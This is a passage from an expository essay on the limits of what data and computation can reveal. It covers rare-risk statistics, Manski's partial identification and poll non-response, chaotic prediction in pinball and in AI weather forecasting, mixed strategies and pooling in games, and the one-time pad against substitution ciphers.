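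A clean record is weak evidence that one option is safer than another. Suppose one operation kills 1 patient in 1,000 and another kills 1 in 100,000. After 300 patients, the more dangerous operation has a 74% chance of a record without deaths, and the safer one has a 99.7% chance. Someone who sees the record of one operation, and initially considers it equally likely to be either, can identify it correctly at most 63% of the time. Getting the 95% upper confidence limit on the death rate down to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients without a death, and getting it down to 1 in a million takes about three million.

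The number of event-free trials needed to rule out a rare risk of probability p is proportional to 1/p, rather than the 1/p² of the inverse-square law, because the outcomes of a rare event also vary less. Comparing two similar risks takes much more data. At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, distinguishing a death rate of 1 in 1,000 from one that is 10% higher takes about 1.6 million patients per option.

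The 3/n figure is an upper limit, and using it as an estimate can distort a decision. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance uses the rule to assign frequencies to some side effects that first appear after a drug reaches the market, which can make them look more common than they are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when they feed into later decisions, and recommends using all the available information about the risk. For example, a surgeon may know how often similar operations cause deaths, and that knowledge can matter more than a record of 100 operations without a death.

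## When more data of the same kind never settles the choice

A larger trial helps only if each additional patient adds some evidence. In an *identification problem*, more observations of the same kind add none, because the data have the same distribution in both states. The uncertainty therefore remains at any sample size, even for a decision maker with perfect records of millions of cases and unlimited time to study them.

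### One set of data, several explanations

The economist Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, separated these problems from sampling error by imagining that the exact probability distribution behind the observations was known, though no finite sample can provide it. More observations of the same kind will not reveal anything that remains unknown even then. Two explanations that imply the same distribution are *observationally equivalent*. A quantity is *identifiable* if it has the same value in every explanation that accepted theory allows and that is observationally equivalent to the true one.

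Koopmans's leading example is a market in which only prices and sales are recorded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that buyers want 100 − 2p units at a price of p and sellers offer 10 + p units, and that both amounts also shift randomly from year to year. On average, the price is 30 and sales are 40. Each year's figures satisfy both equations, so they also satisfy any weighted average of the two. Two thirds of the demand equation plus one third of the supply equation gives 70 − p, which slopes downwards as a demand curve should. Koopmans describes a prankster who passes off such a mixture as the real demand equation, and no analysis of any number of observations can detect the substitution. A government planning a tax would need to know which equation is true, because a price rise of 1 reduces demand by 2 units under the true equation but by only 1 under the false one.

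Koopmans's solution combines a different kind of observation with an assumption. If rainfall affects the harvest but not how much people want to buy, wet and dry years shift the supply curve and so trace out the demand curve. Any mixture of the two equations now contains rainfall, so it can't be mistaken for the demand equation. The supply curve remains unidentified until some other observed factor, such as consumers' income, shifts demand alone. Rainfall can't identify the demand curve if it has no effect on supply or if it also affects demand.

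For most of the twentieth century, economists treated identification as all or nothing. When their data did not determine the value of a quantity, they added assumptions until only one value was possible. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes how researchers began in the 1990s to work out the *identified set*, meaning all the values of an unknown quantity that fit both the data and the assumptions they accept. William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey came close to this idea in 1954, when they proposed calculating worst-case errors for surveys with missing answers, but Cochran later judged the resulting figures too large to be useful.

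### How far missing answers can move an average

Take an outcome that lies between 0 and 1, such as whether a person supports a candidate (1 for yes, 0 for no). Let r be the share of the population that would answer a survey, m the average among those people and g the average among everyone else. Then:

Population average = r·m + (1 − r)·g

Suppose a share r of the people in a poll's sample respond, with an average answer of m on a scale from 0 to 1, and let g be the average answer the others would have given. A larger sample lets the pollster estimate r and m more precisely, but the responses contain no information about g. Without assumptions, g can be anything from 0 to 1, so the population average lies between r·m and r·m + (1 − r). The width of that interval is 1 − r, the share who don't respond, at any sample size.

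*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) examines a 2024 *New York Times*/Siena College poll. Among respondents who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump to Joe Biden. But the pollsters had called more than 113,000 voters and only 1,532 had taken part, a response rate below 1.4%. If none of the people who did not respond preferred Trump, his support would be 0.544 × 0.0136, or about 0.7%. If all of them did, it would be 98.6 percentage points higher, or about 99.4%. Without assumptions about those people, his support could be anywhere in between.

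The published margin of error was 2.8 percentage points, because it covered only the luck of the draw among people willing to respond. Dominitz and Manski propose a total margin of error that includes the worst possible bias:

Total margin of error = ½ √(r²/N + (1 − r)²)

Here N is the number of respondents. For this poll the formula gives 49.3 points, and it would still give 49.3 points with infinitely many respondents, because the second term does not contain N. The same formula gives a total margin of 10.8 points for a poll with 100 respondents and a response rate of 80%.

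Pollsters usually try to correct for non-response by weighting. If few young people respond, each young respondent counts for more. This corrects for differences in response rates between age groups, but young people who respond may still differ from young people who don't. If pollsters know nothing about the people who don't respond, weighting leaves the interval exactly as wide as before.

Nobody seriously thought Trump's support might be 1% or 99%, and election polls normally come far closer to the result than 49 points. But relying on that record means assuming that today's non-respondents resemble those of earlier elections. Dominitz and Manski accept that past polls can help narrow the interval if there are good reasons to think conditions have stayed similar.

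### The treatment each patient did not take

Suppose half of all patients with some illness chose treatment A and half chose treatment B. The recovery rate was 70% among those who took A and 60% among those who took B. A health service wants to know which treatment would cure more people if everybody took it.

The records include every patient's outcome, but only under the treatment that patient received. Nobody saw how the A group would have done on B or the B group on A, so half of the outcomes are missing for each treatment. A's average over all patients is 0.5 × 0.70 plus 0.5 times an unknown rate between 0 and 1, so it lies in [0.35, 0.85]. B's average is 0.5 × 0.60 plus 0.5 times another unknown rate between 0 and 1, so it lies in [0.30, 0.80].

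At one extreme, everyone in the A group would have recovered on B, and nobody in the B group would have recovered on A. Then B cures 80% of patients and A cures 35%. At the other extreme, everyone in the B group would have recovered on A, and nobody in the A group would have recovered on B. Then A cures 85% and B cures 30%. Both extremes produce the same records, so no number of these records can show which treatment is better. A randomised trial with about 390 patients per treatment could detect a ten-point difference.

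The same problem would arise with any other numbers. Each treatment's interval is as wide as the share of patients who took the other treatment. Those shares add up to 1, so the interval for the difference between the treatments is always exactly 1 wide, and a little algebra shows that it always includes zero. In this example, it runs from −0.45 to 0.55.

### Choosing when either treatment may be better

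The health service still has to choose, and it can do so by expected payoff if it is willing to assign probabilities to the two unseen recovery rates. A is better unless the A group's unseen rate on B is more than 10 points above the B group's unseen rate on A. An adviser who considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely for both rates expects 60% of patients to recover on A and 55% on B, and recommends A. Another adviser suspects that healthier patients chose A, and puts the unseen rates at 85% for the A group on B and 60% for the B group on A. This adviser expects 65% of patients to recover on A and 72.5% on B, and recommends B. Each adviser has reached the Bayes value for their own prior. More records of the same kind won't resolve their disagreement, because those records give no information about the two unseen rates.

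Decision theorists have also developed criteria that need no probabilities. The *maximin* criterion picks the option with the best worst case. A cures at least 35% of patients and B at least 30%, so maximin selects A. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage criticised this criterion as too pessimistic and suggested *minimax regret* instead, which picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

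Giving everyone A loses at most 0.45, which happens when B is better, and giving everyone B loses at most 0.55, which happens when A is better. If every patient must get the same treatment, minimax regret therefore also selects A. A health service that can split its patients between the two treatments can lower the maximum regret. If a share d gets B, the largest loss is 0.45 × (1 − d) when B is better and 0.55 × d when A is better. The maximum regret is lowest when these are equal, at d = 0.45, where it is about 0.25.

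| Policy | Recovery rate if B is better by the maximum | Recovery rate if A is better by the maximum | Lowest possible recovery rate | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets A | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Everyone gets B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 45% get B, 55% get A | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

In *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, Manski (2009) defends such splits as a way to cope with ignorance, much as an investor spreads money over several assets. If patients are assigned at random, the split also generates the missing experimental data. One objection is that splitting treats identical patients differently. A Bayesian might add that the 45% figure comes entirely from two extreme states that hardly anyone finds plausible. Both objections have some force, but acting on the second requires deciding which states to leave out, and the records provide no basis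 for that decision.

None of these criteria is best in every state. Giving everyone B is best if B is better by the maximum, and giving everyone A is best if A is better by the maximum. To be best in both states, a rule would have to assign different options in each, which is impossible when the data are the same. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that cases with a best rule "are rare and uninteresting."

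A decision rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) proved that every rule is admissible in a large class of problems with normally distributed data. In these problems, admissibility cannot eliminate even absurd rules, such as adopting a policy only when the evidence for it looks poor.

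Suppose some other rule does at least as well as the absurd one in every state, and consider two states that produce the same data, one where the policy is good and one where it is bad. The other rule must adopt the policy at least as often as the absurd rule in the first state and at most as often in the second. Since the data are the same in both states, the two rules must adopt it equally often. With normally distributed data, this can hold across a whole range of such states only if the two rules are practically identical, so no rule improves on the absurd one. The absurd rule still conflicts with common sense, which suggests that common sense relies on assumptions that the formal problem leaves out.

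The same paper shows that maximin keeps the status quo whatever the data are. Minimax regret does use the data, but if the identified set is wide enough, infinitely many rules satisfy it. All of these rules sometimes randomise, and they can recommend quite different policies after the same result. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a planner should follow the sign of the estimated effect when the identification problem is small relative to the sampling error, randomise to some extent when it is larger, and ignore the data when it is severe enough.

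### What assumptions buy

Applied researchers most often assume that data are *missing at random*, meaning that whether an outcome is missing has nothing to do with its value. In the example, the B group would then have recovered on A at the same rate as the A group did, and vice versa. The averages would be 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B, making A the better choice. No test on the observed data can check this assumption, because the observed data would be the same if it were false.

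Statistical agencies often build the assumption into the data themselves by *imputation*, which fills the gaps with artificial values. In *Inference with Imputed Data* (2022), Manski discusses a US household survey in which 38% of the families interviewed in 2011 had missing income data. The Census Bureau filled each gap with an answer drawn from similar respondents, which gave a poverty rate of 17.6%. Without assumptions, the rate could have been anywhere from 13.9% to 33.9%. (This interval is narrower than the missing share, presumably because many of the families had reported enough income to show that they were not poor.)

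The statistician Donald Rubin recommended imputing the missing values several times and combining the results. Manski objects that repetition only better approximates the average of whatever distribution the analyst assumed. Imputed values come from the observed ones and a random number generator, so the completed data set is a garbling of the incomplete one and contains no more information about the missing values.

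Rubin also argued that the assumption becomes more credible as researchers record more background variables about each person, because those variables are then more likely to explain who is missing. Suppose the records in the treatment example also include severity. In the group given A, 80% of cases were mild, against 25% in the group given B. A cured 80% of its mild cases and 30% of its severe ones, while B cured 90% of its mild cases and 50% of its severe ones. The overall cure rates are still 70% for A and 60% for B. But if outcomes are missing at random among patients of equal severity, A would cure 56% of all patients and B would cure 71%, so B becomes the better choice.

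Manski replied that no general principle guarantees that adding variables makes the assumption better. The assumption can hold without a variable and fail once researchers include that variable. Imagine 400 voters, half of whom support a candidate. Half of the supporters and half of the opponents respond to a poll, so the simple average among respondents is correct, at 50%. Suppose that supporting the candidate and being inclined to respond to polls each make people more likely to read a certain newspaper. Its readers are 80 of the 100 supporters who respond, 40 of the 100 supporters who don't, 40 of the 100 opponents who respond, and none of the 100 opponents who don't.

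A careful pollster notices that newspaper readers make up 60% of respondents but only 40% of voters, and gives them less weight. Support is 67% among the readers who respond and 25% among the other respondents, so the weighted estimate is 0.4 × 67% + 0.6 × 25%, or about 42%. The unweighted estimate of about 50% was correct, and adjusting for the extra variable made it wrong. Rubin's advice is sound when the recorded variables are the ones that drive both missingness and outcomes, as severity did. That depends on the patients or voters, and recording more variables does not establish it.

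Economists of the 1970s tried to model why data were missing instead. In a standard example, people take a job only if it pays more than some personal minimum, so recorded wages are not typical of what everybody could earn. A *selection model* has one equation for the wage and another for the decision to work, and uses the link between them to infer the unobserved wages. This yields a single answer if the assumptions about the form of the equations are strong enough. Dominitz and Manski report that enthusiasm faded as researchers came to doubt those assumptions.

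A weaker *bounded-variation* assumption limits how far the unseen average can be from the observed one, instead of setting them equal. For the 2024 poll, Dominitz and Manski consider the possibility that Trump's support was between 0 and 10 points lower among non-respondents than among respondents. The best estimate of his support then falls from 54.4% to 49.5%, with a total margin of error of 5.1 points. Unlimited respondents would reduce the margin only to 4.9 points. To conclude that Trump was ahead, one would have to be confident that the gap between respondents and non-respondents was smaller than about 4.5 points.

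The table applies assumptions of different strengths to the two treatments.

| Assumption about the unseen recovery rates | A's average | B's average | Share given B under minimax regret | Maximum regret if the assumption is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 to 0.85 | 0.30 to 0.80 | 45% | 0.25 |
| Within 20 points of the observed rate for the same treatment | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 25% | 0.075 |
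| Missing at random | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0% | 0 |
| Missing at random among patients of equal severity | 0.56 | 0.71 | 100% | 0 |

The assumptions in the last two rows both imply zero regret, but they lead to opposite treatment choices. If the last row is right, a health service that relied on the simpler assumption would lose about 15 points, twice the maximum regret in the second row. The second row's assumption would also be false, since the unseen rates would differ from the observed ones by 22 and 27.5 points. Manski's *Law of Decreasing Credibility* states that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. He recommends starting with no assumptions and adding them one at a time to see what each contributes. He also rejects accepting the simplest explanation that fits.

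Some assumptions narrow the range of possible answers by using a further detail in the records, such as which clinician treated each patient. In an example of Manski's, the bounds on patients' probability of survival are [0.4, 0.7] for one clinician, [0.2, 0.6] for another and [0.5, 1] for a third. If it is credible that the three clinicians' patients have the same chance of survival, that chance must lie in all three intervals, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The lower bound comes from the widest interval and the upper bound from the second widest. The data can also refute an assumption like this, because it would be false if the intervals did not overlap.

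Researchers broadly agree that missing-at-random is credible in only one setting, an ideal randomised trial. If a coin toss decides who gets A, the toss has no connection with how anyone would respond, so the A group's recovery rate is a fair estimate of what the B group's would have been on A. This reasoning requires everyone to take the assigned treatment and researchers to learn every outcome. Suppose a large trial loses track of 10% of the patients in each group, and that 70% of the remaining patients recover on A and 60% on B. Without assumptions about the lost patients, A's overall recovery rate could be anywhere from 63% to 73%, and B's from 54% to 64%. These ranges overlap slightly, so a trial with these results can't settle which treatment is better, however large it is.

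## Chaotic systems and opponents who randomise

In a *chaotic* system, small differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially. Finer measurements improve predictions of such a system, so its unpredictability is not strictly an identification problem. But each further step of prediction requires several times the precision of the step before, and forecasters soon need more precision than they can get.

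### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger worked out an example for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Three disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. A ball bounces between the disks without losing speed, and the player wants to keep it there for as long as possible.

Suppose the player's aim is off by a small distance d, so that the ball hits the first disk slightly to one side of the intended point. Because the disk is curved, its surface at that point faces a slightly different way, by an angle of at least d/R. The ball leaves at the same angle to the surface at which it arrived, which doubles the error in its direction to 2d/R. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, its position is off by at least:

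L × 2d/R = 5 × 2d/2 = 5d

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. In 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, to 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so the ball might hit the next disk squarely or miss it. The player can't predict which, because they don't know which of many indistinguishable starting positions the ball had. Better theory or a faster computer wouldn't help, since calculating the path from a known starting position is a simple geometry problem.

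The number of bounces before an initial error d reaches 2 cm is ln(2 cm / d) / ln 5.

| Initial error | Bounces before it reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |

The precision in each row is a thousand times that in the row above, which extends the prediction by ln 1000 / ln 5, or about 4.3, bounces. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, call these logarithmic returns. The returns are even worse if the precision comes from averaging repeated measurements, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of measurements. Predicting one more bounce then takes 25 times as many measurements, and predicting four more takes about 390,000 times as many.

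Quantum mechanics allows something as heavy as a pinball to be aimed much more precisely than an atom's width, the limit AI Impacts relies on when it says no intelligence could get past 12 bounces. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle does limit how precisely anyone can fix a ball's position and velocity together, but the limit shrinks as the mass grows. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, it is about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. (Real disks would spoil the prediction long before that, because the atoms on their surfaces vibrate.) But the number of predictable bounces grows only with the logarithm of the precision, so correcting the ten-million-fold error adds just ten bounces, for a total of about 22.

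### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

The usual estimate is that weather forecasts can't be useful more than about two weeks ahead. People often credit this figure to Edward Lorenz, who made the "butterfly effect" famous. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. The figure came from extrapolating the growth of errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere, where they doubled every five days.

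Lorenz argued in 1969 that weather prediction has a stricter limit than the pinball game. In pinball, every fivefold gain in precision lets us predict one more bounce, so with unlimited precision we could predict any number of bounces. In the atmosphere, errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones such as storm systems, and then spread to the larger scales. Each further gain in precision therefore extends the forecast by less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that halving the error adds one day to the forecast, halving it again adds half a day, and each later halving adds half as much as the one before. Then no improvement in measurement can add more than two days in total.

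Simulations since then have put the limit slightly later. Vonich and Hakim cite one estimate that starting conditions ten times as accurate as today's would extend useful forecasts at middle latitudes to about 15 days. In other simulations, errors levelled off after 17 days at middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. These figures come from running a model twice from nearly identical starting points and watching the runs diverge, so they hold only if small differences grow in the model as they do in the atmosphere.

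For 732 starting times in 2020, Vonich and Hakim compared forecasts from GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, with the actual weather. They then repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to make the forecasts fit better, which reduced the average error at ten days by 86%. For 61 of the dates they fitted the forecasts to 32 days of weather, and these forecasts remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days. They argue that such starting conditions could not exist if small errors made the weather unpredictable after two weeks.

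No forecaster could have used those starting conditions, because computing them required data on the following weeks' weather. The adjustments were also about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the current weather, so observations made at the time could hardly have identified them. The experiment gave GraphCast a much richer signal that included the answer, so it doesn't raise the Bayes value for the data forecasters actually have. At most, it suggests that much better measurements would improve forecasts more than meteorologists thought.

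Even that is now in doubt. When Vonich and Hakim gave the tuned starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, the largest reduction in its error was 21%, at four days, when GraphCast's error fell by 62%. More accurate starting conditions should help any good model, so part of the tuning must have been compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tested this on 36 dates. Tuning only the starting conditions reduced GraphCast's error over ten days by 79%, and tuning only a small set of corrections to the model reduced it by 76%. Since either adjustment can produce nearly the same fit, a good fit is weak evidence that the error came from the starting conditions. Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's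 forecast. With this filter, the new starting conditions reduced GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%, while the reduction in Pangu-Weather's error rose from 14% to 21%. They ask where meaningful shadowing ends and overfitting begins, and say they are now less sure that the 30-day result shows a longer limit.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution about what AI models can show. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, they found that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect in Lorenz's strong sense. The models' forecasts are still chaotic, but very small errors don't grow especially fast in them, whereas they do in physics-based models. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports the same weakness in four recent models. Vonich and Hakim suggest that the fast growth of small errors may matter less to large weather systems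 than meteorologists assume. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing effect to the training data, which leave out small, fast processes.

They tested this explanation on a set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. An AI model trained on all the variables at every time step reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of a model trained only on the slow variables at longer intervals. Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that advances one hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days. Part of that difference may arise because the hourly version applies an imperfect network 24 times as often.

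Discarding detail can improve a forecast, even though a garbling never has a higher Bayes value than the original signal. The Bayes result assumes an ideal reasoner, and these models are far from ideal. They are trained on about 40 years of records, and they apparently do better by learning the average effect of small processes than by tracking each one.

### A day gained on hurricanes

Nobody knows exactly where the limit lies, so people can easily mistake a pause in progress for the limit itself. In *Have We Reached the Limits of Predictability for Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasting?* (2018), Landsea and Cangialosi, who both worked at the US National Hurricane Center, observed that improvements in predicting hurricanes' paths had slowed or perhaps stopped. NOAA's *On the limits of tropical cyclone track prediction* quotes their suggestion that the limit "is near or has already been reached."

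Eight years later, Cangialosi co-authored a paper in *Nature* on an AI model that did much better. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. That much progress normally takes about a decade. The gain was measured on storms from 2023 and 2024, and it covers their strength and wind structure as well as their paths.

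The model has since done well on new storms. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported in September that the model had predicted storms' paths more accurately than any other public model that year, in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. In October, Hurricane Isaias hit Florida near Destin. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that conventional models had at first pointed to southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's had pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

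The model gained the extra day without better instruments. It starts from ordinary data on the global atmosphere at a resolution of 28 km, much coarser than specialised hurricane models use, and it learned from archives of past weather and nearly 5,000 past storms. The information needed for better forecasts was therefore already available, and the apparent limit in 2018 was largely room for improvement. The gain is little help in locating the true limit, because a three-day forecast can become as good as a two-day one whether that limit is two weeks or four.

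Official hurricane forecasts could still be somewhat more accurate with the information already available. The National Hurricane Center's forecasters can see the AI model's output as well as live data from aircraft and satellites, so on average they should do at least as well as the model, if only by copying it. Yet Lowry found their official predictions of storms' paths less accurate than the model's. That may be partly because the forecasters aren't only trying to minimise average error. Dan Brown of the center told AFP, in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. A forecast that reverses every six hours is hard for an evacuating city to use, even if its average error is low.

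### Control without long-range prediction

A player who can't predict a pinball beyond 12 bounces can still be very good at pinball. AI Impacts notes that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They mostly keep the ball away from the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic. Their skill is in choosing shots whose payoff doesn't depend on motion they can't predict.

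When chaos can't be avoided, feedback can often contain it. Suppose a player can nudge the ball after each bounce so that it arrives within 0.1 mm of the intended point on the next disk. The next bounce turns that error into 0.5 mm, and another nudge brings it back to 0.1 mm. These corrections keep the ball in play indefinitely, whereas without them the same precision would last about three bounces. Each correction requires only about 2.3 bits of information, enough to locate the ball within one fifth of its possible range. A plan made in advance would need the information for every future bounce at the start.

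Some systems can be stabilised without measurements. For example, an upside-down pendulum stays upright if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough.

To control a chaotic system, the controller must act before the error grows too large, and push hard enough to correct it. Nobody can do this to a hurricane. A tiny push to a chaotic system can have an enormous effect later on, but choosing the right push requires predicting its effect, so the controller can exploit this sensitivity only within the period it can forecast.

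A decision maker can also prepare for the range of possible outcomes, and knowing their odds may be enough to do that. Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of chaotic motion are often predictable even when the motion is not. For example, an insurer can price cover for storm damage in 2030 without knowing when any storm will hit. This approach fails when the statistics also change unpredictably, or when the system can settle into any of several patterns and nobody knows which.

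### Opponents who toss a coin

An opponent can create the same kind of ignorance deliberately. In *matching pennies*, two players each choose heads or tails in secret. The matcher wins $1 from the other player, the hider, if the choices agree, and pays $1 if they differ. If the hider chooses heads with probability p, a matcher who always chooses heads wins with probability p, and one who always chooses tails wins with probability 1 − p. A hider who tosses a fair coin makes p = 0.5, so the matcher has a 50% chance of winning with either choice or any mixture of the two.

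If the hider has already tossed and covered the coin, the result is an ordinary unknown state that a hidden camera might reveal. But no camera can help if the hider tosses the coin after the matcher has committed to a choice, because the total variation distance between the signals preceding heads and tails is then zero.

Game theorists call a random choice like this a *mixed strategy*. The best mixture isn't always 50–50. Suppose the hider pays $3 if both players choose heads and $1 if both choose tails, and receives $2 if they differ. A hider who chooses heads three times in eight wins an average of 12.5 cents per round whatever the matcher does. The average is 5/8 × $2 − 3/8 × $3 if the matcher chooses heads, and 3/8 × $2 − 5/8 × $1 if the matcher chooses tails. A hider who tossed a fair coin instead would lose an average of 50 cents per round to a matcher who always chose heads.

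Randomising protects a player from being exploited, but it also keeps the player from exploiting a weak opponent. In ordinary matching pennies, a player who tosses a fair coin breaks even on average, however well or badly the opponent plays. To do better, the player has to predict the opponent's choices and respond to them, which creates a pattern the opponent could exploit in turn.

People are bad at randomising in their heads. They tend to switch too often and avoid long runs of the same choice. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs each built a machine that played matching pennies against people and usually won by detecting patterns in their earlier choices.

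If a hider switches between heads and tails 60% of the time, the two are still equally common, so counting them doesn't help the matcher. But a matcher who always names the opposite of the hider's last choice wins 60% of rounds, or an average of 20 cents per round. By the conventional standards for trials, it takes about 200 rounds to establish that the hider switches 60% of the time and not 50%. A better reasoner can gain an advantage by finding subtler patterns in the same record, but that advantage disappears once the hider chooses by flipping a coin.

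### Opponents who all act alike

Opponents can also hide an existing state without randomising. Suppose a country has a strong army with a probability of 60%, and a weak one otherwise. A hostile neighbour would gain 1 by attacking if the army is weak and lose 1 if it is strong. The country can hold a military parade, which lowers its payoff by 1. An attack lowers the country's payoff by 2 if its army is strong and by 5 if it is weak.

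Suppose the neighbour would take the absence of a parade as a sign of weakness and attack. Then both types of country hold parades, since 1 is less than either 2 or 5. After seeing a parade, the neighbour still puts the chance of a strong army at 60%. It expects to lose 0.2 by attacking, so it does not attack. Nobody can gain by acting differently, given how the others act, which makes this an *equilibrium*. Game theorists call it a *pooling equilibrium* because both types of country act alike.

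In this equilibrium, the neighbour's Bayes value is 0, and no analysis of the parades will raise it. If the neighbour knew the country's true strength, it would attack only when the country was weak, for an expected gain of 0.4.

Pooling lasts only while weak countries gain by imitating strong ones. If holding a parade reduced a weak country's payoff by 6, it would rather be attacked, so only strong countries would hold parades and the neighbour could tell them apart. A satellite that could count tanks would also let the neighbour tell them apart. The neighbour would therefore gain more by finding an action that a weak country wouldn't benefit from copying, or by collecting another kind of data, than by studying the parades more closely.

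### When knowing more is a disadvantage

Extra information can't hurt a single decision maker who uses it well, and the same is true in *zero-sum* games such as matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a spy who is right 80% of the time tells the matcher what the hider has chosen. The matcher wins 80% of rounds by following the spy. The hider can't change that by choosing differently, even if they know about the spy.

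The general argument uses the payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Extra information can't lower this guarantee, since the player can still follow the old strategy. In a zero-sum game, the opponent maximises its own payoff by minimising the player's, so in equilibrium each player gets exactly what it can guarantee. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, prove that more information can't hurt a player in a broad class of these games, including those with continuous signals and choices.

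They build on a result by Marcin Pęski that extends Blackwell's theorem from single decisions to zero-sum games. In the simplest case, the players' signals are independent given the state. A change in the signals then leaves a player at least as well off in every zero-sum game if and only if the player's old signal is a garbling of the new one and the opponent's new signal is a garbling of the old one. A player who can't learn more about the state can therefore sometimes do just as well by making sure the opponent learns less.

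In other games, information can hurt the player who receives it. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel give an example in which someone draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 guesses the colour aloud, and then Player 2 guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they name different colours, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

When neither player has seen the card, Player 2 does best by naming the colour Player 1 didn't name, for an expected $3 instead of a certain $2. Player 1 then also expects $3. When both have seen the card, both name its true colour and get only $2 each.

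| Who has seen the card | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $3 | $3 |
| Both players, openly | $2 | $2 |
| Only Player 1, and Player 2 knows this | $2 | $2 |
| Only Player 1, in secret | $6 | $0 |
| Only Player 2 | $1 | $4 |

If Player 2 knows that Player 1 has seen the card, Player 2 repeats Player 1's guess. Player 1 can still guarantee $2 but loses the extra dollar that depended on Player 2 choosing the other colour. Promising to ignore the card doesn't help. If Player 2 believed the promise and named the other colour, Player 1 would get $6 by naming the card's actual colour, so Player 2 has no reason to believe it. Player 1 should therefore be willing to pay up to $1 not to see the card, as long as Player 2 can check that Player 1 hasn't looked.

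## What more computation can extract from the same data

Someone who intercepts a coded message may fail to read it because the coded text fits many messages equally well, or because it fits only one and finding that one takes a lot of work. Faster computers and cleverer codebreakers help only with the second problem.

### A cipher that nobody can break

In a *one-time pad*, the sender and the receiver share a secret key, a random string of letters as long as the message. The sender numbers the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds each letter of the key to the corresponding letter of the message, subtracting 26 if the sum is above 25. The receiver subtracts the key to get the message back.

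Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts the encrypted message XQJWLB. If the key was XXQWJR, the message was ATTACK. If the key was UMESYY, it was DEFEND. For every possible six-letter message, exactly one key produces XQJWLB, and all 309 million keys were equally likely. The intercepted text therefore had the same probability whatever the message was, so the total variation distance between its distributions under ATTACK and DEFEND is zero. An eavesdropper who thought ATTACK 70% likely beforehand should still think so. Trying every key would only produce a list of all six-letter strings, which the eavesdropper could have written without intercepting anything.

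Claude Shannon published a proof in 1949 that this holds for messages of any length, provided the key is random, secret and never reused.

### When a cipher has only one solution

A *simple substitution cipher* replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, using the same substitutions throughout the message. It has 26! possible keys, or about 2^88.4. That is far more than the one-time pad has for six letters, but the number doesn't grow with the message's length, so long messages can be read without the key.

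Shannon's argument compares the number of keys with the rarity of sensible text. If all strings of letters were equally common, each letter would carry log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits of information. English carries only about 1.5 bits per letter, because spelling, grammar and meaning make much of it predictable. So of the 2^(4.7n) strings of n letters, only about 2^(1.5n) are sensible English. If a wrong key turns the coded text into a more or less random string, that string makes sense with a probability of 2^(−3.2n). The expected number of wrong keys that give sensible text is therefore:

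2^88.4 × 2^(−3.2n) = 2^(88.4 − 3.2n)

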